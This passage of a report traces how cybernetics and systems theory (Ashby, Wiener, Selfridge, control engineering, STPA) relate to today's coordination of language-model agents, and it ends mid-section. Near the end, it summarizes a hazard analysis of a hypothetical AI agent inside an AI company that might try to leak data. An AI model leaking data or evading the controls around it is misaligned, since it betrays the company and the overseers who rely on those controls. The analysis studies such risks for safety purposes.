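# Whether the Cybernetics and Systems Theory of the 1950s to 1970s Still Inform the Coordination of AI Agents

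## The ideas, and what has to be coordinated today

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. It took shape in the 1940s and 1950s among mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and psychiatrists who noticed that very different things regulate themselves in a similar way. A steam engine's governor, a radar-guided searchlight and a warm-blooded animal each act, sense the result, and adjust the next action. Systems theory developed alongside cybernetics and looked for principles that would hold for any organised whole, whether of cells, people or machines. By the end of the 1970s much of the technical work had moved into separate fields such as control engineering and computer science.

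Software developers now build systems out of many AI agents. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes, chooses and acts. Today it usually runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. When several agents share a job, their designers have to decide which agent does what and what happens when one is wrong. Cybernetics dealt with the same general problem of regulating a whole through parts that act partly on their own. Designers of agent teams may have inherited its answers, worked them out afresh, or borrowed only its vocabulary. It is also an open question whether those answers hold when the parts can learn.

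This report refers often to five people. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named cybernetics after the Greek word for a steersman and set out its programme in *Cybernetics* (1948). W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), an English psychiatrist, developed much of its exact theory, including the law of requisite variety, which concerns how many different responses a regulator needs. Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British management consultant, applied cybernetics to companies and governments and devised the Viable System Model, a general account of how an organisation regulates itself. Ludwig von Bertalanffy (1901–1972), an Austrian biologist, argued for a "general system theory" that would serve all the sciences. Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was an American political scientist and economist who helped found artificial intelligence. He argued in 1962 that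 complex systems tend to be hierarchies of nearly independent parts, because a system with stable sub-assemblies can survive interruptions as it grows.

### The feedback loop

A thermostat shows the basic mechanism. Someone chooses a set point, say 20 °C. A sensor measures the room's temperature. The controller compares the measurement with the set point and turns on a heater if the room is too cold. The heater changes the temperature, which changes the next measurement, so cause and effect form a loop. Engineers call this negative feedback because the heater's action reduces the deviation from the set point.

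Two quantities decide how well the loop works. Gain is the strength of the correction for a given error. Delay is the time between a change in the room and the controller's response to it. Take a room at 16 °C with a unit that can both heat and cool, and ignore the heat that leaks through the walls. Every ten minutes the controller moves the temperature by the gain multiplied by the measured error:

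new temperature = old temperature + gain × (20 − measured temperature)

The table gives the temperature in °C for several settings. In the last two rows, the measurement is ten minutes old, and the room had been at 16 °C for a while before the unit came on.

| Setting | Start | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min | 40 min | 50 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.5, no delay | 16 | 18 | 19 | 19.5 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
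| Gain 1, no delay | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gain 1.5, no delay | 16 | 22 | 19 | 20.5 | 19.8 | 20.1 |
| Gain 2.5, no delay | 16 | 26 | 11 | 33.5 | −0.3 | 50.4 |
| Gain 0.5, 10 min delay | 16 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 21 | 20.5 |
| Gain 1, 10 min delay | 16 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 20 | 16 |

A gain of 1 is ideal when readings are fresh, but when they are one interval old, the same gain makes the room swing between 16 and 24 °C forever. The room reaches 20 °C after ten minutes, but the controller is still using the reading of 16 and adds another four degrees. In this simple model, the swings die away only if the gain stays below 2 with fresh readings, below 1 with readings one interval old, and below about 0.62 with readings two intervals old. A designer who cannot get information sooner therefore has to make smaller corrections.

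In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby observes that many thermostats settle into a small regular oscillation. He still counts them as stable because an observer can say what range the temperature will stay in. A thermostat set at 37 °C and pushed to 40 °C, for example, might stay between 36 and 40 °C from then on. If the person who assembled it reversed one component, each deviation would produce a larger one, which is positive feedback. Ashby remarks that nobody could then give a limit to the temperature without considering the melting point of the solder.

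In his book he also argues that stability belongs to a whole system, not to any of its parts, which matters a good deal for teams of agents. In a gas thermostat, the temperature swells a capsule, which moves a lever, which turns a tap. The tap changes the flow of gas, which changes the flame, which heats the capsule. A designer can get five of these effects right and still build a heater that runs out of control if the sixth works in the wrong direction. More generally, two stable systems may become unstable when connected, and two unstable ones may become stable.

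Feedback of this kind also has a built-in weakness, because it responds only after an error has begun. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, gives the example of a heated water bath into which someone is about to put a cold flask. The thermostat gets no information about the flask until the water starts to cool. A regulator that acts only on errors can therefore never be perfect, since perfect regulation would leave it no errors to act on. A mouse that runs when it sees a cat does better because it responds to the threat before it is harmed.

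### Homeostasis, ultrastability and variety

Homeostasis means keeping a few essential variables within the limits a system needs to survive or function. Ashby took the concept from the physiologist Walter Cannon and used blood sugar as one example. When the concentration falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline and the liver turns its stores into glucose. Low blood sugar also stimulates appetite. When the concentration climbs too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin, the muscles and skin take up glucose, and above 0.18 per cent the kidneys excrete some of it. Several mechanisms protect one variable, and the aim is to stay inside a range, which is less strict than hitting a set point. Keeping the essential variables steady also requires a lot of activity elsewhere. A cat beside a fire keeps its skin comfortable by moving whenever the fire burns up or dies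 down.

Ashby went further and defined adaptive behaviour as behaviour that keeps the essential variables within their limits. He saw that, by this definition, the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes at Syracuse would seem to be the better adapted of the two. He admitted that the question was not easy to answer and said he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures. The goals also have to come from outside the theory. In the 1956 book, Ashby assumes throughout that someone has already decided which outcomes are acceptable, and asks only how to secure them.

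Ashby called a system ultrastable if it changes its own way of responding when its essential variables leave their limits. His example in *Design for a Brain* is an autopilot that keeps an aeroplane level. If a mechanic connects it in reverse to the ailerons (the hinged surfaces on the wings that control roll), it will respond to a small roll by continually making the roll worse. An ultrastable autopilot would start with the same mistake, but once the roll passed a critical angle, its internal connections would jump to a new setting, and they would keep changing until a setting brought the plane back to level. Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides, describes this as a secondary feedback that changes the system's parameters, so one loop handles ordinary disturbances and a second loop alters the first.

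Ashby built the homeostat, an electrical machine of four connected units, to test the reasoning. He thought the principle would save a designer a great deal of work. On his account, an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to be stable, while an ultrastable one needs about six things specified. But the ultrastable system has to search for a stable setting with nothing to guide it, and the aeroplane would have to stay in the air through every bad setting it tried.

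Variety is the number of states, disturbances or responses that an observer can distinguish, so it depends on the observer. Ashby gives the example of a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. The arms can form 64 combinations, but a distant observer who cannot tell one arm from the other can distinguish only 36. People often state variety as a logarithm to base 2, in bits, so that they can add separate sources of variety together. If a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart (3 bits) and his wife can tell the sexes apart (1 bit), together they can distinguish sixteen kinds of chick (4 bits).

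### What coordinating agents involves

Suppose a company asks a group of agents to move its booking software to a new database. The first problem is to divide the task. One agent could rewrite the program's queries, another could convert the stored records, and a third could write tests. But these pieces depend on one another, so if the first agent renames a field, the other two need the new name.

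Passing that information on is hard because a language model works from a limited amount of text at a time. Agents therefore often send each other summaries, which leave things out. How much a message conveys also depends on what else the sender could have said. Ashby imagines two prisoners of war in different countries who each send their wives the words "I am well". One country lets prisoners choose between being well, slightly ill and seriously ill, while the other permits only "I am well". The first wife learns something about her husband's health, but the second learns only that he is alive. Similarly, an agent that can only report "finished" cannot indicate whether its work is any good.

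Agents also come into conflict. Two of them may edit the same file or choose incompatible date formats, and the system needs a rule for deciding which version stands. Simple rules can fail in the way Ashby described for connected systems. For example, one agent may write distances in miles and another in kilometres, each with the instruction to match the other. They would agree after one correction if only one of them switched, but if both switch at the same time, they swap units and do so again in every later round.

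Results also have to be checked, whether by automatic tests, another agent or a person. The check acts as the sensor in a feedback loop, and the delay is the amount of work that agents build on a mistake before anyone runs the check. A reviewing agent that runs on the same model as the agent it reviews may well miss the same things. Finally, designers need to stop errors from spreading. If one agent wrongly reports that all the stored times are in London time, a second may copy the claim into its notes, and a third may take the repetition as confirmation. This is positive feedback, and the usual defences are to isolate the agents from one another, make them go back to the original data, or undo the work back to the last version that passed its tests.

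The difficulty of each of these problems depends on how the agents are arranged. In the simplest arrangement, agents work without exchanging messages, and a program picks or merges their answers. One agent's error cannot spread to the others, but the agents cannot correct each other while they work. In a group of equals, any agent may write to any other. The number of possible pairs among n agents is n(n − 1)/2, so six agents have 15 channels between them and thirteen have 78. An orchestrator, which is an agent or a fixed program that assigns work to other agents and combines their results, reduces the number of channels. One orchestrator with five workers needs only five, but any misunderstanding by the orchestrator reaches the whole team. Orchestrators can also be nested. One at the top might direct three others with three workers each, which makes thirteen agents and twelve channels, but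 a worker's information can be lost in the two rounds of summary before it reaches the top. Designers can mix these arrangements within one system.

Most agents in such teams do not change their underlying model during a job. They adjust to one another through the text they read and through the harness, which is everything in an agent except the model: its instructions, tools, tests, memory and limits. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, by contrast, researchers train several agents together by reward, often in a game or a simulation, and each agent's behavior changes during training. Because every agent is part of the others' environment, each faces an environment whose rules keep changing, a condition researchers call non-stationarity. The two kinds overlap, because developers can also use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents as a team.

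The difference matters for cybernetics because Ashby's definition of stability assumes a system whose rules of behaviour stay fixed. He points out in *Design for a Brain* that nobody can test a thermostat's stability while some arbitrary interference keeps upsetting it, and a partner that is learning can look much like such an interference. Ashby's partial answer was to widen the system's boundary so that the changing settings also count as variables, which gives the enlarged system fixed rules again. This took his homeostat from four variables to eight, but it could add billions for a team of neural networks, and it is far from clear that the enlarged description would help anyone design the team.

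### Descent, rediscovery and redescription

One way an old idea can reach a new design is by descent, meaning that someone handed it down through a book, a teacher or an earlier system. The best evidence of descent is a citation for a specific design choice, or the designer's own testimony. The University of Illinois Archives credit Ashby's 1956 book with influencing Beer and the systems theorist Roger Conant. Such a claim is much stronger when the later author's own writings support it.

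Rediscovery means that people arrived at the same idea independently. Showing it requires a similar design and some reason to believe that there was no contact. The lack of contact is difficult to establish because a missing citation proves very little. An engineer may have learned feedback control from a textbook that never mentions Wiener. The word "cybernetics" is a small example. Asaro reports in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that the physicist André-Marie Ampère had already formed a French version of it for the science of government, and that Wiener did not know this when he coined the term in 1947. But both men took the word from the same Greek root, so even these two coinages have a common source.

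Redescription is the use of an old term for a practice that would have been the same without it. A reasonable test is whether removing the term would change any design decision. If a developer chose a retry limit by trial and error and calls it "homeostatic", the word did not affect the choice. Berrisford (2019) makes a similar complaint about management writing in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calling applications of the law to institutions arguably "more art than science". This is one critic's view, published on a personal website, and it does not establish whether the law changed any particular manager's decisions. A single design can also mix the categories, as when a team inherits feedback control from engineering, arrives independently at something like ultrastability, and adds Ashby's name afterwards.

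The available evidence is stronger for some of these possibilities than for others. Letters, conference records and reference lists can show that an idea had reached a particular person by a given date. They are weaker evidence of influence, because people read much that they never use. Present designers' accounts of what they drew on are the most direct evidence of descent, though designers may forget their sources or add respectable ones after the system is finished.

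If a theorem's assumptions fit a team of agents, its conclusion holds for that team, even if nobody who built the team has heard of the theorem. A result from the 1950s could therefore be relevant now without having influenced how agents are built. Most of the disagreement is about whether the assumptions fit, which may include a known list of disturbances or parts that do not change.

Controlled experiments can show whether an arrangement causes better or worse results, because the researchers change one thing and hold the rest steady. Their findings apply to particular tasks and models, and may not hold for a stronger model. Reports on systems that organisations ran cover what experiments tend to leave out, such as costs, tired operators and faults that appear only after months. But these reports seldom include a comparison, so if a factory did well under a cybernetic plan, we usually cannot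 tell how it would have done under an ordinary one. Their writers also often have a stake in the outcome.

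## Historical documents: how the ideas passed into computing

### The split of 1956

In the summer of 1956, a small group of mathematicians and engineers met at Dartmouth College to work on what their funding proposal called "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy, a mathematician at the college, had chosen the name partly to avoid association with cybernetics. He explained this some thirty years later in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays by philosophers and sociologists. He thought cybernetics' concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

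McCarthy and the cyberneticians had a real technical disagreement. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes how Wiener's wartime predictor for anti-aircraft fire compared an aircraft's actual path with earlier estimates and used the error to correct the next one. The predictor needed no internal description of the aircraft or the pilot's intentions. McCarthy wanted programs that held facts as symbols and reasoned from them. By his account, Dartmouth was the first meeting where researchers publicly stressed programming computers instead of building special machines, and neither Wiener nor Ashby had thought in those terms. Andrew Pickering draws a similar distinction in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), a history of the British cyberneticians, who he says treated the brain mainly as an organ for acting and adapting, and much less as one for representing the world.

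But the two groups were closely connected. Kline's *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011) draws on unpublished archives and describes the relations between the fields in the 1950s as complex. McCarthy and Claude Shannon included a paper by Ashby in *Automata Studies* (1956), which they edited. Ray Solomonoff, who was at Dartmouth, listed Ashby among the attendees. Herbert Simon, who was also there, had applied the theory of servomechanisms (motors that correct their own position by feedback) to factory production in a 1952 paper. Even McCarthy wrote in his review that Marvin Minsky told him he had been influenced by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who both belonged to Wiener's circle, though not by Wiener himself.

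Asaro makes the bolder claim that the goal-directed search of Ashby's homeostat became central to artificial intelligence. The programs that Simon wrote with Allen Newell also worked by reducing the difference between a present state and a goal, but they chose their next step by rules, while the homeostat tried new settings at random. Without a letter or citation connecting the programs' design to the homeostat, this link is an inference from resemblance.

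Funding helped the name "artificial intelligence" outlast "cybernetics". McCarthy credits the field's quick growth in America to ARPA, a new defence research agency, and to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office. He adds that AI would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade committees of established scientists. Licklider later recalled that he had been a faithful member of Wiener's weekly discussion circle in the 1940s. His office paid for laboratories that trained students under the new name, while cybernetics had few places to train anyone. Its main American home after 1960, a laboratory at the University of Illinois where Ashby taught Roger Conant, closed in the mid-1970s.

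Control engineering developed separately from cybernetics. James Clerk Maxwell analysed the stability of steam-engine governors in 1868, and Harry Nyquist at Bell Laboratories published a general test for the stability of feedback amplifiers in 1932, sixteen years before Wiener's book. By the 1950s the subject had its own textbooks, and in 1957 it gained an international federation. This makes the influence of cybernetics harder to trace in every later case, because a feedback loop in a computer system may descend from the work of Maxwell and Nyquist and owe nothing to Wiener or Ashby.

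*On AI vs/as cybernetics* reproduces a 2018 passage in which the statistician Michael Jordan argued that Wiener's programme has since come to dominate under McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence". Jordan was referring to the programme's ties to statistics, pattern recognition and control theory, which do resemble current machine learning more than McCarthy's logic does. His argument is about how single systems learn, so it does not explain how the ideas reached the people who made many programs work together.

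### Pandemonium and the blackboard

Oliver Selfridge is the best-documented personal link between cybernetics and computing. He was Wiener's graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, read *Cybernetics* before its publication, and took part in the Dartmouth project. In 1958 he presented Pandemonium, a design for recognising patterns such as letters or Morse code, at a symposium near London where Ashby and McCarthy also gave papers. The paper was published in 1959.

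Selfridge called the parts of his program demons. The lowest demons hold the image, and the computational demons above them each measure one feature, such as a crossbar. Each cognitive demon stands for one letter, multiplies each feature's score by a weight and adds up the results. A decision demon picks the letter with the highest total. Suppose an image scores 0.9 for two upright strokes, 0.8 for a crossbar and 0.3 for a pointed top. If the demon for H uses weights of 1, 1 and −1, its total is 1.4. If the demon for A uses 0, 1 and 1, its total is 1.1, so the decision demon picks H.

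Pandemonium also learned from examples that a trainer supplied with the right answers. It changed its weights a little at a time and kept the changes that improved its score. It could drop computational demons that contributed little and build new ones from those that were useful. Like Ashby's ultrastable autopilot, it changed its own way of responding, but it used a score to guide the search.

In 1962 Newell described a way to organise a problem-solving program by imagining workers who all look at the same blackboard, each adding something when he can. He said this was the idea of Selfridge's Pandemonium. Newell then chaired the study group whose report led ARPA to fund research on understanding speech, and his university, Carnegie Mellon, built Hearsay-II, the best-known blackboard system in that programme. Lee Erman and his colleagues reported in 1980 that Hearsay-II interpreted 90 per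 cent of test sentences correctly with a vocabulary of about a thousand words.

Hearsay-II divided the work among modules called knowledge sources. One knew about syllables, another about words, another about grammar. They did not call one another. They read and wrote hypotheses on a shared data structure, the blackboard, with a rating for each. The system ran in a cycle:

1. A knowledge source adds or changes a hypothesis on the blackboard.
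2. The change triggers every knowledge source whose conditions it meets, and each proposes an action.
3. A scheduler estimates how useful each waiting action would be.
4. The scheduler runs the most promising one, which changes the blackboard again.

The cycle stops when one well-rated hypothesis covers the whole sentence or when time runs out. Suppose the acoustic modules cannot tell whether a sound is "by" or "buy". Once another module recognises an author's name in the sound that follows, the grammar module can raise the rating of "by". Evidence from later in the sentence thus corrects a guess about an earlier part, without anyone having to program that order in advance.

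In a team of agents, thirteen modules that share a blackboard need only thirteen channels, instead of the 78 needed to link every pair directly. The drawback is that every module can read and build on a wrong hypothesis that has a high rating.

An unbroken line of people and citations runs from Wiener to Selfridge, Newell and Hearsay-II, but it is less clear which ideas were passed on. The blackboard kept Pandemonium's arrangement of specialists watching a shared situation, which owes little to the theory of feedback in Wiener's book. It left out the part of Pandemonium closest to cybernetics, the adjustment of weights based on their results.

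In *Describing Agentic AI Systems with C4*, Rausch and Wittek (2026) report that many systems of language-model agents resemble blackboards, and they cite Daniel Corkill's 1991 article on the design. In one of their industrial projects, a developer agent writes a test script, a second component runs it on an old program, and the developer agent uses the error report to repair the script until it runs. The agents keep the script in a shared memory. But Rausch and Wittek are classifying what they saw in such projects, and do not say that the builders learned the arrangement from Hearsay-II. They also note that the older styles lack things that agent teams need, such as limits on how far an agent may act alone.

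### The Contract Net

A blackboard system uses central scheduling to decide which part should act next, whereas in Reid Smith's Contract Net, published in 1980, the parts decide this by exchanging messages. Smith designed it for networks of computers with no central controller, and one of his examples was a set of sensors that track vehicles over a wide area. Any computer, or "node" as Smith called it, can be a manager for one task and a contractor for another. The exchange has four main steps.

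The manager announces a task with a brief description of the work, the eligibility requirements, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. Each eligible node compares the announcements it has received and bids on those that suit it best. In the vehicle example, a bid gives the node's position and sensors. The manager compares the bids and awards the task to one or more bidders. A contractor then does the work and reports the result, with interim reports if the manager needs them. A contractor can also split its task and announce the pieces, which creates a hierarchy that lasts only as long as the job.

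In the Contract Net, both the manager and the bidding nodes choose, whereas an orchestrator simply hands out work. A node has more information about its own load than the manager does, and its bid passes on a little of it. But the procedure assigns one task at a time, which can slow the team down. Suppose agent A needs 10 minutes for either of two tasks, while B needs 12 minutes for the first and 60 for the second. If the manager announces the first task alone, A wins it. If A then does not bid while it is busy, B takes the second and the team needs an hour, whereas the opposite assignment would have taken 12 minutes.

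The Contract Net clearly influenced later work, and FIPA, a standards body for software agents, published a version of it as a standard in 2002. Its link to earlier cybernetics is much weaker. Smith took his metaphor from commerce, and he worked among AI researchers who were trying to spread problem-solving over several machines. The interim report gives the manager feedback in a general sense, but one could say the same of any supervised work. One can describe the Contract Net in cybernetic terms, but this evidence doesn't show that its ideas came from cybernetics.

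Team theory, a separate line of mathematical work from the 1950s, also dealt with how people with different information should act together. It reached AI mainly through reinforcement learning.

### IBM's autonomic computing

By 2001 large companies ran so many connected computers that maintaining them had become a serious expense. IBM's manifesto of that year, *Autonomic Computing*, presents the problem as a result of the industry's own success. eWeek reported that Paul Horn, the company's director of research, had borrowed the term from the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as breathing without conscious effort. Cannon had developed the concept of homeostasis from the same part of physiology, but the name alone does not show that Horn had read Cannon or Ashby.

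In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) turned the slogan into a design in which a person sets goals and the system manages itself to meet them. The system consists of autonomic elements, each made up of a managed element, such as a database, and an autonomic manager. The manager runs a four-part loop whose parts share a store of knowledge.

Suppose the goal is for a website to respond within two seconds. The *monitor* part collects response times and finds they have risen to three seconds. The *analyse* part traces the delay to a shortage of processing power on the servers rather than a network fault. The *plan* part calls for two more servers, and the *execute* part starts them. The shared knowledge holds the goal, a description of the system, and records of past events. If the records show that traffic doubles every weekday at nine, the manager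 can add the servers ten minutes beforehand. This addresses the weakness Ashby found in the thermostat.

Documents show that the design drew on control theory and multi-agent research. Slides from IBM (2004) on its DB2 database list control theory, operations research and AI among seven fields with hard problems to solve. The same year, three IBM researchers, led by Joseph Hellerstein, published a textbook with Dawn Tilbury on feedback control for computing systems. Zhu, Uysal and colleagues (2009) addressed a wider group of computer scientists in *What does control theory bring to systems research?* IBM Research's slides *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) use the heading "Multi-agent System Architecture" for elements that make service agreements with one another.

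In a 2005 overview of autonomic computing, Manish Parashar and Salim Hariri cite Ashby directly and explain the field through his ultrastable system and its two loops. His idea had certainly reached the field by then. But autonomic computing's own loop was already two years old, so the citation cannot show where that loop came from.

Kephart and Chess also warned that theories of single-agent learning no longer apply when many elements adapt to one another (the problem of non-stationarity), and that nobody could guarantee the elements would reach a stable state.

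### The Kubernetes control loop

Kubernetes is a program that Google released in 2014 to run other programs across many machines. Its documentation page *Controllers* explains the program's central mechanism by comparing it to a thermostat. The user declares a desired state, and a controller repeatedly compares it with the current state and acts to reduce the difference.

If a user asks for five copies of a web server and the controller counts three, it requests two more. Suppose the controller crashes after creating one of them. When it restarts, it counts four copies and creates one more, without needing to remember how far it had got. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* (Burns, Grant and colleagues, 2016) gives this as the reason for the design. A controller that acts on what it observes can resume after a failure, while one that follows a fixed sequence of steps may lose its place.

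Controllers can also work in layers. One keeps the number of pods at the desired figure, and an autoscaler changes that figure as demand changes. The autoscaler's basic rule is:

new number of pods = current number × (measured load ÷ target load), rounded up

If four pods are using 90 per cent of their processor allowance and the target is 60, the autoscaler therefore increases the number to six. New pods take time to start, so the readings lag behind the correction, and the loop can swing like the heater in the last section. By default, the autoscaler ignores deviations of less than 10 per cent and waits five minutes before removing pods. Engineers have long used both precautions in feedback systems.

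Burns and colleagues say they avoided a central program that directs everything because such programs tend to become brittle when something unexpected happens. In Kubernetes, many small controllers each manage one thing, and their combined effects produce the behaviour of the whole system. This creates a coordination problem, because two controllers may both try to manage the same pod. The designers rely on users to prevent this through careful configuration.

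The designers trace the loop to their own earlier work. Burns and colleagues write that Borg and Omega, two systems that Google built for its own use, had the same loop. All seven references in their article concern software at Google or Kubernetes itself, and none is on control theory or cybernetics.

Brian Grant, who helped found both Omega and Kubernetes, had previously worked on adaptive control, including PID controllers. These standard industrial controllers combine the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. In a Kubernetes Podcast interview, *Borg, Omega, Kubernetes and Beyond, with Brian Grant* (2019), he calls himself a believer in such techniques and says that automation needs a closed loop, with "observability" as well as control. Rudolf Kalman gave "observability" its technical meaning in control theory in 1960.

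Here Grant, a Kubernetes founder, connects control engineering with the kind of system he built, but he does not say that he took the loop from that field. He joined the Borg team in 2009, six years after Borg began. If Borg had the loop from the start, somebody else put it there, perhaps because they had similar training or because restarting from observed facts is an obvious way to survive crashes.

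The link to cybernetics itself is weaker still. "Kubernetes" is Greek for helmsman, and *Kubernetes*, an article by the software consultancy YLD, quotes the project's documentation as saying that "cybernetic" has the same root. Whoever wrote the documentation knew of the connection, but the name is not evidence that cybernetics shaped how the controllers work. More recent comparisons come from people who encountered the system after it was designed. In *Kubernetes runs on feedback loops* (2026), an engineer who builds databases on Kubernetes writes that he kept coming back to the idea that it is really a framework for feedback controllers. His description explains the system well, but it is not evidence of what the designers drew on.

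In *The Kubernetes Control Loop Changed the Question*, Fussell (2026) extends the comparison to AI agents, which also work towards a stated outcome. He runs product development at a company that sells software in this area. He says the comparison is limited because a Kubernetes controller can respond only in ways a developer wrote in advance, while a language model can choose a new kind of action.

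### STAMP and STPA

Safety engineering draws explicitly on systems theory. In 2004 Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a model of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older methods look for a chain of failures, in which one broken part causes the next to break. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, in which an accident occurs because nothing enforced a limit that the system had to stay within. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's sensor and software both worked as their designers had specified, but the lander probably crashed in 1999 because the software mistook the jolt of the legs unfolding for a landing and shut off the engines.

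Leveson cites Bertalanffy and Ashby, and credits Ashby with four conditions for control. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of it, and a way to observe its state. She uses these conditions in her hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers with their commands and feedback, look for commands that could be unsafe, and ask how each might come about.

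An analyst could apply STPA to a team of agents that is changing a company's booking software, with a reviewing agent that approves each change. The analyst would consider four ways a command could go wrong. The reviewer might fail to approve an urgent repair, approve a change that deletes records, or approve a change before the tests have finished. If a command lasts for some time, such as a lock on a file, the reviewer might also end it too soon or too late. The analyst would then look for causes. Perhaps the orchestrator's summary left out a failed test, so the reviewer was misinformed about the software even though each agent followed its instructions.

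Simon Mylius applied the method to advanced AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). He started from a published safety argument for a hypothetical language-model agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak data. He listed the unsafe commands in this setup and worked out in detail how some could arise. He concluded that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss. A single worked example on an imagined deployment cannot show that the method prevents accidents. It is much stronger evidence that the ideas descend from systems theory, because Mylius used Leveson's method by name and Leveson cites her sources in that field.

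### What citation counts can add

No published citation study appears to have traced the influence of cybernetics on AI as such, let alone on the coordination of agents. The nearest is by Cardon and colleagues, who mapped which authors are cited together in 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence. The hundred most cited authors fall into two groups, one around symbolic reasoning and one around neural networks. The study also found that neural networks were more influential in the early cybernetic period, symbolic work from the early 1960s, and neural networks again from the mid-1990s. Articles on deep learning still cite the 1943 paper by McCulloch and Pitts. The study therefore supports a line of descent from cybernetics to neural networks, but its search terms cover neither feedback control nor agents that work together.

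Other studies count papers that use the vocabulary of cybernetics. *Mapping the Evolution of Cybernetics* (Cibu, Delcea and colleagues, 2023) used keywords related to cybernetics to find 4,856 papers from 1975 to 2022, with growth of 7.56 per cent a year. At that rate, yearly output would grow about thirtyfold over the period, so the word did not die out in research. *Bibliometric mapping in the landscape of cybernetics* (Nica, 2024) also maps work that carries the label, and names the journal *Kybernetes* as an influential source. Both methods miss engineers who use an idea without its name.

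Rankless' *W. Ross Ashby*, an automatically compiled page, sorts citations to Ashby's work by field. It lists about 1,800 in management science and operations research and 980 in artificial intelligence. Some citations are counted more than once, since the five largest fields add up to more than the total of 5,300. The figures suggest that AI researchers cite Ashby, though less than management researchers do. They do not show whether a cited work's theory is essential to a design or the paper only mentions it in the introduction.

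### Documented links and likenesses

The documents best support two routes from cybernetics into computing. Ideas passed from person to person, as from Wiener to Selfridge, and through control engineering, which supplied tools to computer scientists who may never have read a book on cybernetics. Ashby's own theory has a well-documented link to safety analysis and a later one to autonomic computing.

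| Link | Best document for it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener to Pandemonium | Selfridge was his graduate student | Contact documented, debt in the design inferred |
| Pandemonium to the blackboard | Newell named it as the same idea in 1962 | Documented |
| Blackboard to present agent teams | Rausch and Wittek's comparison | Likeness |
| Cybernetics to the Contract Net | None | Likeness |
| Control theory to autonomic computing | IBM's slides and textbook of 2004 | Documented for the programme, not for the loop itself |
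| Ashby to autonomic computing | Parashar and Hariri's overview of 2005 | Documented, but later than the loop |
| Borg and Omega to Kubernetes | Burns and colleagues, and Grant's interview | Documented |
| Control theory to Kubernetes | Grant's earlier work on adaptive control | Probable |
| Cybernetics to Kubernetes | The Greek root of the name | Likeness |
| Systems theory to STAMP and STPA | Leveson's citations | Documented |

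Better documents could change some of these grades. McCarthy complained in his review that historians neglect old funding proposals, which often record hopes that researchers left out of their published papers. For Kubernetes, the equivalent would be Google's pre-2009 internal design papers for Borg.

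## What present designers and researchers say they drew on

### The agent frameworks

Much of the software behind today's agent teams is only a few years old, and its builders have often recorded the sources of their designs. Developers usually start from a framework, a library that handles needs common to all teams, such as passing messages and keeping results. Widely used frameworks include LangGraph, Microsoft's AutoGen and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Agent2Agent, which Google announced in April 2025, is a protocol that lets agents from different companies work together.

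LangGraph's developers say in its documentation that they were inspired by Pregel and Apache Beam, two designs for processing large amounts of data, and that the public interface draws on NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. Google engineers described Pregel in 2010 as a system for calculations on very large graphs, such as the links between web pages. Like Pregel, LangGraph runs in rounds. In each round, all agents that have received something new do their work, and the others see the results only in the next round. The run ends when no agent is active and no message is waiting. Pregel's designers credited Leslie Valiant's 1990 model of parallel computing, so this influence comes from work on keeping many processors busy, not from the study of regulation.

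Ashby's analysis still applies to the rounds. If the two agents that write distances, one in miles and the other in kilometres, both ran in the same round, they would change the units back and forth forever. Whether or not a designer has read Ashby, they can fix this by putting the agents in separate rounds.

Microsoft rebuilt AutoGen in early 2025, and its documentation says developers write agents using the actor model, which Carl Hewitt, Peter Bishop and Richard Steiger published in 1973. An actor is a self-contained unit that responds to a message by sending messages, creating new actors, or changing how it will treat the next message. The model dates from the cybernetic period but comes from the artificial intelligence side of the 1956 split. Hewitt worked in the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the 1973 paper is titled "A Universal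 Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence".

OpenAI presents its Agents SDK as the successor to Swarm, an experiment it released in 2024. The main device in both is the handoff, in which one agent passes a whole conversation to another. OpenAI's guide compares this to being transferred during a phone call. Google announced Agent2Agent as a protocol built on ordinary web standards. Each agent publishes a "card" describing what it can do, which other agents use to decide where to send a task. This resembles the Contract Net without the bidding, though the announcement does not mention Smith's work.

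None of these statements mentions cybernetics. The designers name other sources, which is better evidence than a missing citation alone. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), an academic account, gives a similar ancestry. It traces language-model agents to older AI designs that reacted directly to what they sensed, planned with a model of the world, or kept separate records of their beliefs, desires and intentions. It also describes the modern agent as a "closed-loop control architecture". The agent proposes a step, checks it against a policy, calls a tool, records the result and repeats the process, up to a fixed number of times. Feedback seems to have reached this literature as common engineering knowledge that no longer needs a source.

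### Guides and sensors

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, uses the word "cybernetic" in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2 April 2026). She describes two kinds of controls that people can build around a coding agent to make its work more reliable: guides, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, which check what it has done. Engineers call these feedforward and feedback. Ashby drew the same distinction with his examples of the mouse and the water bath.

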